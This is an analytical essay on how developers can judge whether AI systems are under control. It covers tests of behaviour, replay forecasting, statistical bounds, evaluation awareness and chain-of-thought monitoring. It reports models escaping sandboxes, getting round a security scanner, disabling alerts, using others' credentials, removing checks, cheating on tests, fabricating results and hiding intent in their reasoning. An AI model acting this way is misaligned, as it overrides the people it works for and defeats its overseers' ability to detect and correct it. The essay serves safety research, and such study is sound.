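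Aviation also does not support leaving the judging until later. Regulators certify a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and investigators study flight recorders after a crash. According to a commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, some people even draw the opposite lesson from aviation's history, saying that the Wright brothers solved control first while rival builders installed engines and crashed for lack of reliable steering. The commenter considers this account "very revisionist".

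### As models surpass their checkers

Hubinger replies to the optimists that people can still review what present models do. If a reviewer can read a record of a model's actions and recognise a fault, she has what he calls ground truth, a reliable verdict that developers can use to correct the model. If the model is smarter than she is, its work may be too complex for her to follow or its faults too subtle to catch. Developers then lose the verdicts they need to correct it. In November 2025, he thought that models were still well within the range that people could check. Reviewers sometimes needed AI help with transcripts, but only because of their length.

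He says the same of the misaligned models found so far. They wrote their bad intentions in their chains of thought, misbehaved openly and were fooled by invented scenarios, so researchers could easily confirm that something was wrong. He expects later models to hide their misalignment better, partly because they will be more capable.

His other reason concerns the characters, or personas, that a model learns to imitate from its training text. A weak model can imitate a science fiction robot fairly well, but it is bad at imitating what a real superintelligence would do. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so in a weak model it favours the fictional robot. As the model improves, imitating the superintelligence becomes more successful. This new persona might be aligned, but if it is not, it will be much harder to catch. Hubinger thinks the crude blackmail seen in tests comes from a persona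 close to the fictional robot.

Leike agrees about the limit. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says researchers are still working "on easy mode". He expects that once they no longer understand a model's actions on many tasks, the work will feel like raising a score on a test they cannot see and do not fully trust.

Ten months after Hubinger wrote, Pachocki reported that chains of thought were becoming a less reliable guide. This weakens Garriga-Alonso's reply to the objection he takes most seriously, that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that they are also too weak to keep any schemes out of their chains of thought, and that nobody has seen them plotting there to take over the world. This was good evidence while researchers could trust what they read, but it becomes weaker as models get better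 at thinking without writing, even if those models are perfectly aligned.

The premise that checking gets harder has exceptions, such as mathematical proofs. Hubinger sees another possible exception in interpretability, research that tries to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but it may be no better at keeping signs of the pretence out of its internal activity. He knows of no fundamental reason why checks on internal activity should get harder with scale. For now, the premise is well supported for judgements of behaviour, but whether it holds when people can examine the network itself is unsettled.

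### The case no test covers

Good checks might still not be enough. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, separates the time before any AI could kill everyone from the time after. Developers can safely run tests only in the earlier period, but the results have to hold in the later one.

They imagine someone considering making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. Making Bob mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job. Making an AI falsely believe that it could take over would not be enough either, because an AI that falls for a fake weapon is less capable than one that builds a real weapon and understands it in detail. Researchers could try to reproduce the state of mind an AI would have if it held real power, but they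 would then be relying on an untested theory of how its mind works and how it changes as it becomes more capable.

Even a large amount of evidence can mislead. Newtonian mechanics made accurate predictions in a thousand areas, but anyone who had used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have failed. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. A regulator would have had to forbid the launch because of these anomalies, despite everything else scientists knew.

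If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a favourable judgement could do harm by giving people the confidence to build something they otherwise wouldn't. They conclude that the world should stop advancing the frontier of AI.

One response is that people may have time to study systems that are close to being dangerous. A commenter on *The Problem* estimated that a three-year window with near-human systems would make a takeover look about three times less likely. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counters that continuous progress "does not change the need to generalize" from failures people can observe to failures that would kill them.

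Both comments may be right. Slow progress does not remove the gap, but researchers have to extrapolate less at each step. The boundary may also be blurred, because an AI's chance of overpowering people depends on factors like computer security and how many copies are running. Some systems might overestimate their chances, try too early and fail visibly. But people cannot count on such warnings, because a system that waited for a better chance would give none.

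The objection applies much more to favourable results than to unfavourable ones. If Bob abuses his power over the town, nobody should make him dictator of the country, even though good behaviour in the town would have proved little. Similarly, failed tests of weaker systems can give people good reason to stop, even if passing those tests would not be enough reason to continue.

A more serious problem is that Pachocki relies on checking because researchers have no theory of generalization, but they need at least a partial theory to apply a check's results to conditions it did not include. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching space probes, which engineers have occasionally got right on the first try because they solidly understood what they were doing. By this reasoning, understanding has to come before judging control.

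Hubinger proposes something in between. When developers can no longer reliably evaluate the finished model, he wants them to rely on a training method they have already tested on model organisms, which are models researchers have deliberately misaligned in a known way. Because the researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can tell whether the method fixes it. He also wants developers to get better at predicting how a given kind of training will generalize. When they used the method on a stronger system, they would still be assuming that it works on misalignment they did not create.

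### What waiting costs

The remaining premise compares the losses from the two errors. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of *L* and a delay a loss of *D*, in the same units. The probability of catastrophe is *p* if people go ahead and *q* if they wait. The expected loss is *pL* for going ahead and *qL* + *D* for waiting, so waiting is better when *p* − *q* is greater than *D*/*L*. If the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as the delay, waiting is better only if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a far smaller reduction could justify the delay.

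Anyone who says a false alarm causes only delay is assuming that *q* is zero. Pachocki gives reasons to think it is not. He calls defence against other people's AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he sees a narrow window in which defenders can use the best available ones to secure critical systems. He expects agents trained for malicious purposes to go beyond what their operators intended, and AI to make other dangers possible, such as engineered pathogens. Defenders will need powerful AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new kinds of protection.

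Decker adds that a delay lets other companies catch up, and that the current leaders are at least reasonably concerned with safety. He was criticising *AI 2040*, which proposes pausing AI at a high level of ability and using it to research alignment. A reader replied below his article that the plan would slow every AI project in the world and monitor newly made computing hardware, so less careful developers could not overtake the rest. This answers Decker only if a worldwide agreement holds, since a company that waits alone could still be overtaken.

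The need for defence does not justify skipping the judgement about control, though. Pachocki says the defenders' AI must be aligned as well as powerful, and warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness. A misaligned system that protects a country's power grid has the access it is supposed to deny attackers. Existing models can do some of the defensive work, so the need to secure today's software is not in itself a reason to train a much stronger model.

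The comparison of errors is the weakest premise in the argument, because waiting can also carry irreversible risks, but the case for learning to judge control does not depend entirely on it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* warns that ambiguous evidence "could be fatal", because people would have to either gamble on a superhuman system or block it. Better evidence makes both mistakes less likely, so it is valuable both to people who fear delay and to people who fear the system.

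### Methods, time and coordination

The obvious argument for putting alignment methods first is that judging a system does not make it safer. Hubinger told Garriga-Alonso that researchers could plausibly learn to identify misaligned models reliably and still have no good way to fix them. A model trained against the detector might learn to evade it rather than become aligned. Developers who could judge models very well but had no working alignment methods could do little except stop.

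Work on alignment and monitoring is also hard to separate from general progress in AI. Pachocki writes that the two have mostly been intertwined. Training on human feedback was key to the early assistants, and researchers could monitor chains of thought only once models produced useful ones. OpenAI saw the potential of this monitoring while it was developing its first reasoning models. Researchers could hardly have perfected this way of judging models before the models had the ability it relies on.

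Other people put time first. *How hard a problem is alignment* guesses that the field has done 10–20% of the necessary work, and says it should more than double its growth rate and, if possible, buy more time. According to Transformer, Greenblatt has written that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with the political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety. AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not produce it without regulation. He says their systems would have to be millions of times safer to reach the levels of risk that people accept from nuclear reactors.

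Judging control takes time, and a company that releases a model after a few weeks leaves little time for it. But countries or companies that agree to wait until a system is safe must also agree on what would show that it is safe. Otherwise, each will end the wait when it suits them. Anthropic's delay has this weakness, because the company decides for itself when it is satisfied. Work on judging and work on coordination therefore have to proceed together, and neither clearly comes first.

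### In what sense "first"

Pachocki himself writes that validation is "arguably" more important than alignment techniques, "in practice" and "at present". These qualifications are reasonable because the ranking could change. With a good theory of generalization, researchers could rely less on checking. If they could reliably detect misalignment but not fix it, they would gain more from better alignment techniques. The argument does not establish that validation is the most important problem in general, and no one has shown where another year of research would reduce the risk most.

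The case for putting judging first is stronger as a matter of logic. Whether alignment is easy or hard, a developer cannot reasonably claim that a system is safe without some way of telling. The optimists accept this in practice, since Leike relies on audits, Garriga-Alonso on readable reasoning and Decker on testing and inspection. They disagree with Hubinger, and with Yudkowsky and Soares, about how long such evidence will remain good enough.

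The conclusion is too strict as a claim about timing, because developers cannot finish learning to judge a new kind of system before one exists. They can still require enough evidence before each step that would make a mistaken judgement more harmful. One such step is giving agents tools and a possible route to the internet, since the July attack happened during testing, long before any release. Others are letting a model help design its successor and putting a model in charge of critical infrastructure.

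## What tests of behaviour can show

The most direct way to learn how a model behaves is to give it a task and look at the result. OpenAI describes three ways it does this in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026). It runs fixed tests for kinds of failure it already knows about, observes models during training and real use, and has AI agents search for failures nobody has seen yet. OpenAI concedes that it cannot put a model into every situation the model might meet. Any method shows people only a sample of behaviour, and they have to judge how well it represents the rest.

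### Fixed tests

A fixed test is a set of tasks with written criteria for grading what the model does. OpenAI often builds one after finding a particular kind of failure, then runs it on later models. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the two models it released in November, check whether agents get around explicit prohibitions or carry out unauthorized requests from other agents. They also check whether a model hides what kept it from finishing a task, and whether it destroys or exposes data in realistic work settings.

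OpenAI can compare successive models and notice when one gets worse because the tasks stay the same. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time and concludes from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone cannot establish this, since two models may do equally well because they are equally aligned or because the newer one has faults that an older test does not cover.

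Small changes to a test can also change the result a lot. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes a 2025 test in which GPT-5 could falsify a log. It acted deceptively in 3.4% of cases when the instructions stated its goal weakly, and in 21% when they stated it strongly. The model's true rate of deception depends on how forcefully its users express themselves, so neither figure gives that rate.

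Testers must also decide what counts as a pass. In the summer of 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks to estimate the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider any of its figures robust. METR was testing the model's ability, but the cheating made that ability impossible to measure.

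Comparing different companies' models is harder still. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the most aligned model available. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* asks how OpenAI defines "aligned" and why it ranks Astra above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If a company builds its tests around its own past failures, the tests can show that it has reduced those failures, but they are a poor basis for ranking a competitor's model, which may fail in other ways.

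### Observing and replaying real use

Real use includes situations that nobody thought to test. In one example from OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts. OpenAI also tracks misbehaviour that its monitors flag during reinforcement learning, and uses this record to decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run.

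Observation has several weaknesses, most of which OpenAI acknowledges. Its monitors may miss misbehaviour. When a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the model would have done next. People inside OpenAI mostly use the models for AI research, so their experience may not carry over to a bank or a hospital. Users and tasks also change, so it is hard to tell whether a new model behaves better than the last one or has received easier work.

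Replaying old conversations avoids that last problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does it. The researchers remove identifying details from a real conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next response. Another model checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share of responses that show a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is public, they apply the same checks to its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

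The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Across three of those releases, forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The researchers also compared replay with an older method that uses prompts known to have provoked earlier models. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the older method did so in 7.

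For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model, did nearly as well as replay. Replay was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no better on average. Its advantage was clearer among the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model differs from its predecessor, which is also when developers most need a warning.

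The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method. They trace most of the largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

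The main experiments left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They also tested only single responses, although some harmful behaviour develops over many steps. The same automated graders produced both the forecasts and the "actual" rates. If the graders miss a kind of deception before release, they will probably miss it afterwards too, and the forecast will look accurate.

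Replaying an agent's work is harder, because a new model may run a command that the old one never tried. OpenAI has another language model invent a plausible reply to such a command, using a snapshot of the code and records of the original session. According to Transformer, OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own employees and estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol did something users would not expect and would strongly object to in about one task in 400. OpenAI described the absolute number as low, but whether it is low depends on the action, and OpenAI's examples included making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

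### Searching for failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in ordinary use, or too dangerous to wait for. OpenAI therefore gives auditor agents large amounts of computing power to look for them. An auditor changes a task or its surroundings, observes how the model responds, and uses what it learns to choose the next attempt. The automated audit that Leike relied on at Anthropic is the same type of method.

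OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks and removing validation checks that blocked them. Models also tried to escape a sandbox to recover lost data, and made up replacement records without telling the user. When an audit reveals a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the failure and builds a new test around it. It can also check whether its safeguards would have detected and contained the behaviour.

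An audit can prove that a failure is possible, but it does not show how common the failure is, because the auditor deliberately seeks out unusual conditions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that auditors may find behaviour so rare that no user would ever encounter it, or look in the wrong places and miss behaviour that users will encounter.

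An audit that finds no fault is good evidence that a model has none only if the auditor would probably have found one that was there. Developers can estimate this probability by giving auditors models with planted faults. In 2023, OpenAI proposed testing its detection methods this way. It has not yet said how often its auditors miss a fault, but it plans to publish more results and to make these audits a core part of its safety cases. Some audits also examine a model's internal activity, which may reveal a fault that its behaviour does not.

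### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose for now that a test reproduces real use perfectly. Each run of the model has the same probability *p* of causing a serious failure, the runs are independent, and the testers notice every failure. The probability of seeing no failure in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually ask for the value of *p* at which the luck would have a probability of only 5%:

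(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. To show that failures happen less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without a failure.

The bound looks much less impressive beside the number of times people use a popular model. For a product that completes ten million runs a day, it works out as follows:

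| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 every ten days |

The three million trials amount to about seven hours of use, and they cannot rule out an average of ten failures a day. In general, to show that a product will average less than one failure over some period, testers must run it without a failure for three times the use it gets in that period. Ruling out an average of one catastrophe a year would take three years' worth of trials.

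Even a very low failure rate can mean many failures when a model produces millions of outputs. OpenAI estimated from replayed conversations that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, even without additional protections. That would still leave 4,660 violations in every ten million outputs. For new kinds of misalignment, Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold at about 0.003%, which is about 300 cases a day for a model producing ten million outputs a day.

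If a grader catches only half of all failures, testers need twice as many trials to establish the same upper bound on the failure rate. If they see one failure in *n* trials instead of none, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If they repair the model, they have to restart the count, because the repaired model is a different system.

Engineers reached similar conclusions about ordinary software long before language models. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) showed that if a program has run for a time *t* without failing, and nothing else is known about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for another *t* without failing is only one half. If every failure rate λ is equally likely at the start, then after a period *t* without failure the probability density of λ is *t*e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying this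 by e^(−λ*t*), the chance of surviving another period *t*, and integrating over λ gives 1/2. A year without failure therefore gives no confidence, on its own, that the program will run for the next hundred years without failing.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, examines software on which lives depend. Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A single copy of the program would have to run without failure for more than 340,000 years to demonstrate this by the 3/*n* rule. Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions' failure rates are multiplied together. This works only if the versions fail independently, and programs by different teams can fail on the same inputs.

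Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, but even ten thousand copies would need about 34 years to complete those three billion hours. The copies are also identical and may influence one another, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which some 700 agents joined. At ten million runs a day, a failure rate of one in a million might mean ten unrelated failures daily, or 700 agents failing together every 70 days. These patterns have the same average failure rate but need very different safeguards, and tests of agents working alone would not reveal the group failures.

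### Forecasting failures before they appear

The 3/*n* rule uses only the fact that each trial was clean. But some clean trials come closer to failure than others. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times out of 100, a tester who asks once will probably see a refusal and record a pass. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, instead measure each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that a response to it will show the unwanted behaviour.

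Much of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. A larger collection of requests is likely to contain a worse one, and the researchers found that the highest probability rises fairly regularly as the collection grows. Suppose that among 1,000 test requests, the one at the edge of the top 1% succeeds once in 10,000 attempts (10⁻⁴) and the one at the edge of the top 0.1% succeeds once in 1,000 (10⁻³). Going from one request in a hundred to one in a thousand shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.25 for the worst request in 10,000 and about −1.69 for the worst in 100,000. That last request would succeed about once in 50 attempts, although the worst request in the original test succeeded only about once in 1,000.

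The actual method uses ten points rather than two. The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and take the ten requests with the highest scores. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ is nearly a straight line when ψ is large, so they fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to the number of requests they expect after release.

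The researchers tested their forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst result from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across test sets of various sizes, that share fell to 72%. Their method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed all the scores followed a bell curve. Underestimates matter because they make a developer more likely to release a model.

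They also asked whether harmless-looking instructions could make a model choose a misaligned action. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions, such as one that turned the model into a health assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the test set had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, a modest improvement on the bell-curve method's 0.18. A model's answer to such a question may differ from what it would do as an agent.

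Developers who know which behaviour to look for can learn more from such forecasts than from a count of passes. But Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, while real products receive millions or billions of requests. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. If a model misbehaves only under a condition that never occurs in the test, such as having real control over a company's servers, the test scores may not reflect this, and the forecast will be wrong.

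More recent work measures very small probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts adaptive multilevel splitting, a technique from statistical physics that divides a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, an event with a one-in-a-million probability could be divided into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened. Researchers can estimate the probability of each step from a moderate number of samples. The results could be inputs to Jones's forecasts. Other researchers try to estimate rare failures from a model's internal structure.

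### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations are valid only if the model would behave the same way in use as in the test. A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, even if the tasks are identical.

If 100 of 1,000 models that look alike are misaligned, and a test catches 80% of misaligned models and passes every aligned one, then 20 misaligned models pass along with the 900 aligned ones. A model known only to have passed has a 20/920 chance of being misaligned, or about 2%, which is a useful reduction from the 10% chance before the test.

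If a misaligned model recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test catches only 8 of the original 100 misaligned models, which is 80% of the 10 that fail to recognise it. The other 92 pass, so the chance that a passing model is misaligned is 92/992, or about 9%, which is almost the same as before the test.

Running more tests helps less if the tests share an artificial feature that gives them away. If each misaligned model has a fresh 10% chance of being fooled by every new test, thirty passes in a row would reduce the chance that a passing model is misaligned from 9% to below 1%. But if 90 of the 100 misaligned models recognise every test by a shared feature, those 90 will pass however many tests there are, and the chance can't fall below 90/990, or 9.1%. Varying the tests is therefore more useful than adding similar ones.

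In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, published a study that found "covert actions" in leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The findings gave developers reason to track this behaviour and to worry about models that knew what the testers were looking for. In separate tests of GPT-5, Apollo found that in 48% of samples the model reasoned about how it would be graded, and in 14% it showed awareness that the test concerned alignment. Apollo concluded that it could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere.

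Evaluation awareness soon began to affect what testers could conclude. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reported that this awareness had influenced the results of alignment tests by March 2026. According to *Igor Ivanov’s Shortform*, Apollo cited strong evaluation awareness as one reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI now also studies a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight that is not part of the situation in front of it. Forkast reported from OpenAI's system card that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in writing more often than GPT-5.5. thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

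These measurements depend heavily on what models write in their reasoning, and OpenAI warns that metagaming may not remain readable there. If models write less about being tested, they may be recognising fewer tests or no longer mentioning the ones they recognise. Awareness is also not the same as dishonesty, since a well-aligned model may mention an unrealistic detail and then do exactly what it would have done anyway.

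The effect may extend to tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's biology tests suggested little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while one outside group found large improvements and another found mixed results. thezvi favours the explanation that the model recognised some tests and did not try its hardest. This is speculation, since the groups used different tests and that could also explain the different results, but a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying.

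Tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in similar situations in real use, and found that models with high rates of metagaming respected them more often in real use. This is surprising because one would expect a model to behave better when it knows somebody is watching.

OpenAI thinks the gap depends partly on what a model believes the test is about. A model might treat a warning in an obviously artificial exercise as part of the puzzle but take the same warning seriously when someone's files could be damaged. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on a mistaken belief about their test.

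So evaluation awareness does not always make a model look safer than it is, and the 9% in the example is only one possible result. Developers cannot correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every score, because they do not know whether it makes the scores too high or too low. The scores can still help a developer choose between two models, even if the failure rate is wrong for both. OpenAI found that models that did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use.

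More realistic tests reduce evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues found that models showed far less of it when they continued real conversations than in traditional tests, and about as much as in actual use. Agents are harder to test realistically, because a simulated tool may give inconsistent replies. OpenAI also reports that stronger models are better at spotting such inconsistencies, and that an environment that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Developers therefore have to keep checking their tests against behaviour in real use, where mistakes can already do harm.

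### Failures that take longer than the test

A test can also miss a failure because it ends too soon. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When OpenAI gave some of its staff access, the model misbehaved in ways that no test before release had detected.

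In one case, OpenAI had a model work on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack. The competition's instructions called for posting results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

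Those earlier models might have passed a test for respecting a sandbox because they lacked persistence, whether or not they were inclined to follow the rules. The 3/*n* rule doesn't help here, because if a failure takes an hour of repeated attempts, testers could run a billion ten-minute trials and never see it. An improvement in ability had made the old record of good behaviour less relevant, although the sandbox and its rules had not changed.

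In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt, and the model found a way around the scanner. It said it was doing this in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI points out that each step may look acceptable by itself when the whole sequence is not. A test that grades actions one at a time can pass each of them while the agent does something nobody would have approved.

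OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the work from start to finish and can interrupt it. Then it replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, and it restored limited access.

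The replay is encouraging, but the sample was small. OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour again, partly by chance and partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. The situations came from known failures, so they test the repair better than they test what the next model might do. OpenAI did find that improvement on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, which suggests that the improvement carried over to some extent.

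OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access. That statement covered only internal use of one model, and in the same month OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face. A record without incidents is weak evidence unless people know how much of the activity was monitored.

### What a clean record supports

If a developer replays three million of last month's coding tasks with a new model and finds no attack on an outside system, it can say with 95% confidence that the model would make such an attack in fewer than one in a million tasks of the same kind. This holds only if the tasks were independent, the graders would have recognised every attack, and the model would have acted the same way outside the test. The developer can test the graders by planting failures for them to find. It can check part of the last condition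 by comparing forecasts with behaviour after release, as Williams and colleagues did, but only for failures that happen often enough to measure.

The claim covers the tested version of the model, with the same tools and permissions, for tasks of similar length. The developer needs new evidence if it trains the model further, lets agents communicate or allows them to work for a week instead of an hour. Even if the developer changes nothing, the record becomes less representative over time. Jones and colleagues note that people who want to misuse a model adjust their requests to how it responds, and that ordinary users find new uses for it as its abilities grow.

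Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and to clarify which tests it had built after training. The distinction matters because a model may do well on a familiar kind of test without having learned the principle behind it. Good behaviour in tests unlike its training is better evidence that alignment generalizes.

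The practical value of a clean record depends on how much harm a failure would do. If the failure is deleting a file that the user can restore, an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate may be more than enough, and continued observation will improve the estimate with little harm. If the failure must not happen even once, developers cannot collect enough clean trials before release or safely collect them afterwards.

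## What monitoring of a model's reasoning and internals can show

Developers could learn more from each trial if they could see why a model acts as it does, because they could spot a bad intention before it caused harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that a model's chain of thought offers this opportunity, but warned that it might not last. The paper had roughly forty authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

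A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually another AI model, that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, have the model try again, or ask a person to look. Korbak and colleagues report that, in reasoning flagged by these monitors, models about to cheat or damage a task often wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage."

### Why a model would write down a bad intention

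During reinforcement learning, a model writes some reasoning and then produces a result, such as a working program. If the grader sees only the result, training makes the reasoning more likely to the extent that it led to a good score, whatever else it contained. A model that writes "Let's hack" and then cheats gets the same reward as one that cheats without comment, so training does not push it to leave the remark out.

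Suppose that cheating on a task earns 1 point and an honest attempt fails and earns nothing. A developer notices the remarks about hacking and deducts half a point whenever the reasoning looks suspicious:

| What the model does | Reward for the result alone | Reward with the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 |

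Before the deduction for reasoning that mentions cheating, the model earned the same reward for cheating whether or not its reasoning mentioned it. After the deduction, cheating without mentioning it earns the most reward, so training pushes the model towards doing that. A deduction meant to reduce cheating may therefore reduce the evidence of it instead.

Developers have always shaped a model's ordinary answers in this way, by rewarding answers that look helpful and harmless. A pleasant answer is therefore weak evidence of good intentions. Reasoning that nobody has graded is better evidence, and Pachocki says OpenAI has tried to follow a rule of not supervising it. That rule was the main reason OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Korbak and colleagues explain that if customers could read the reasoning, the developer would come under pressure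 to make it look safe and inoffensive.

Pachocki claims only that the model has no "direct" incentive to hide anything, and indirect incentives remain. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give answers that look good may also change how it reasons. If human raters see the reasoning, it can affect their ratings, which developers then use to train automated graders. Even a developer who never grades reasoning may use a monitor to find tasks on which models cheat, and fix those tasks before the next training run. The cheating that remains after repeated runs will tend to be the kind the monitor misses.

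Leaving a model's reasoning unsupervised also has drawbacks. Training only on results gives a model no incentive to hide its reasoning, but also none to keep it readable. Earlier experiments found that language models trained this way can drift away from ordinary English. Learning from human text gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do, but Korbak and colleagues warn that much more reinforcement learning could weaken it. They also think that some supervision of reasoning might make models considerably better aligned, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment.

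### Reasoning that a task requires

Even a model with no incentive to hide anything might not write down a bad intention if it can act without doing so. How much a model can do without writing depends on its architecture. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model can send a result back to the first layer only by writing a token and reading it on the next pass.

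A model can take only a limited number of steps without writing anything down. If a network has 100 layers that can each do one step, a problem with 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before takes at least ten passes, so the model must write something down at least nine times. For such problems, the chain of thought is the model's working memory. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe harms to require this kind of reasoning, particularly those in which a system must plan ahead and avoid detection, but they concede that not every dangerous action requires much reasoning.

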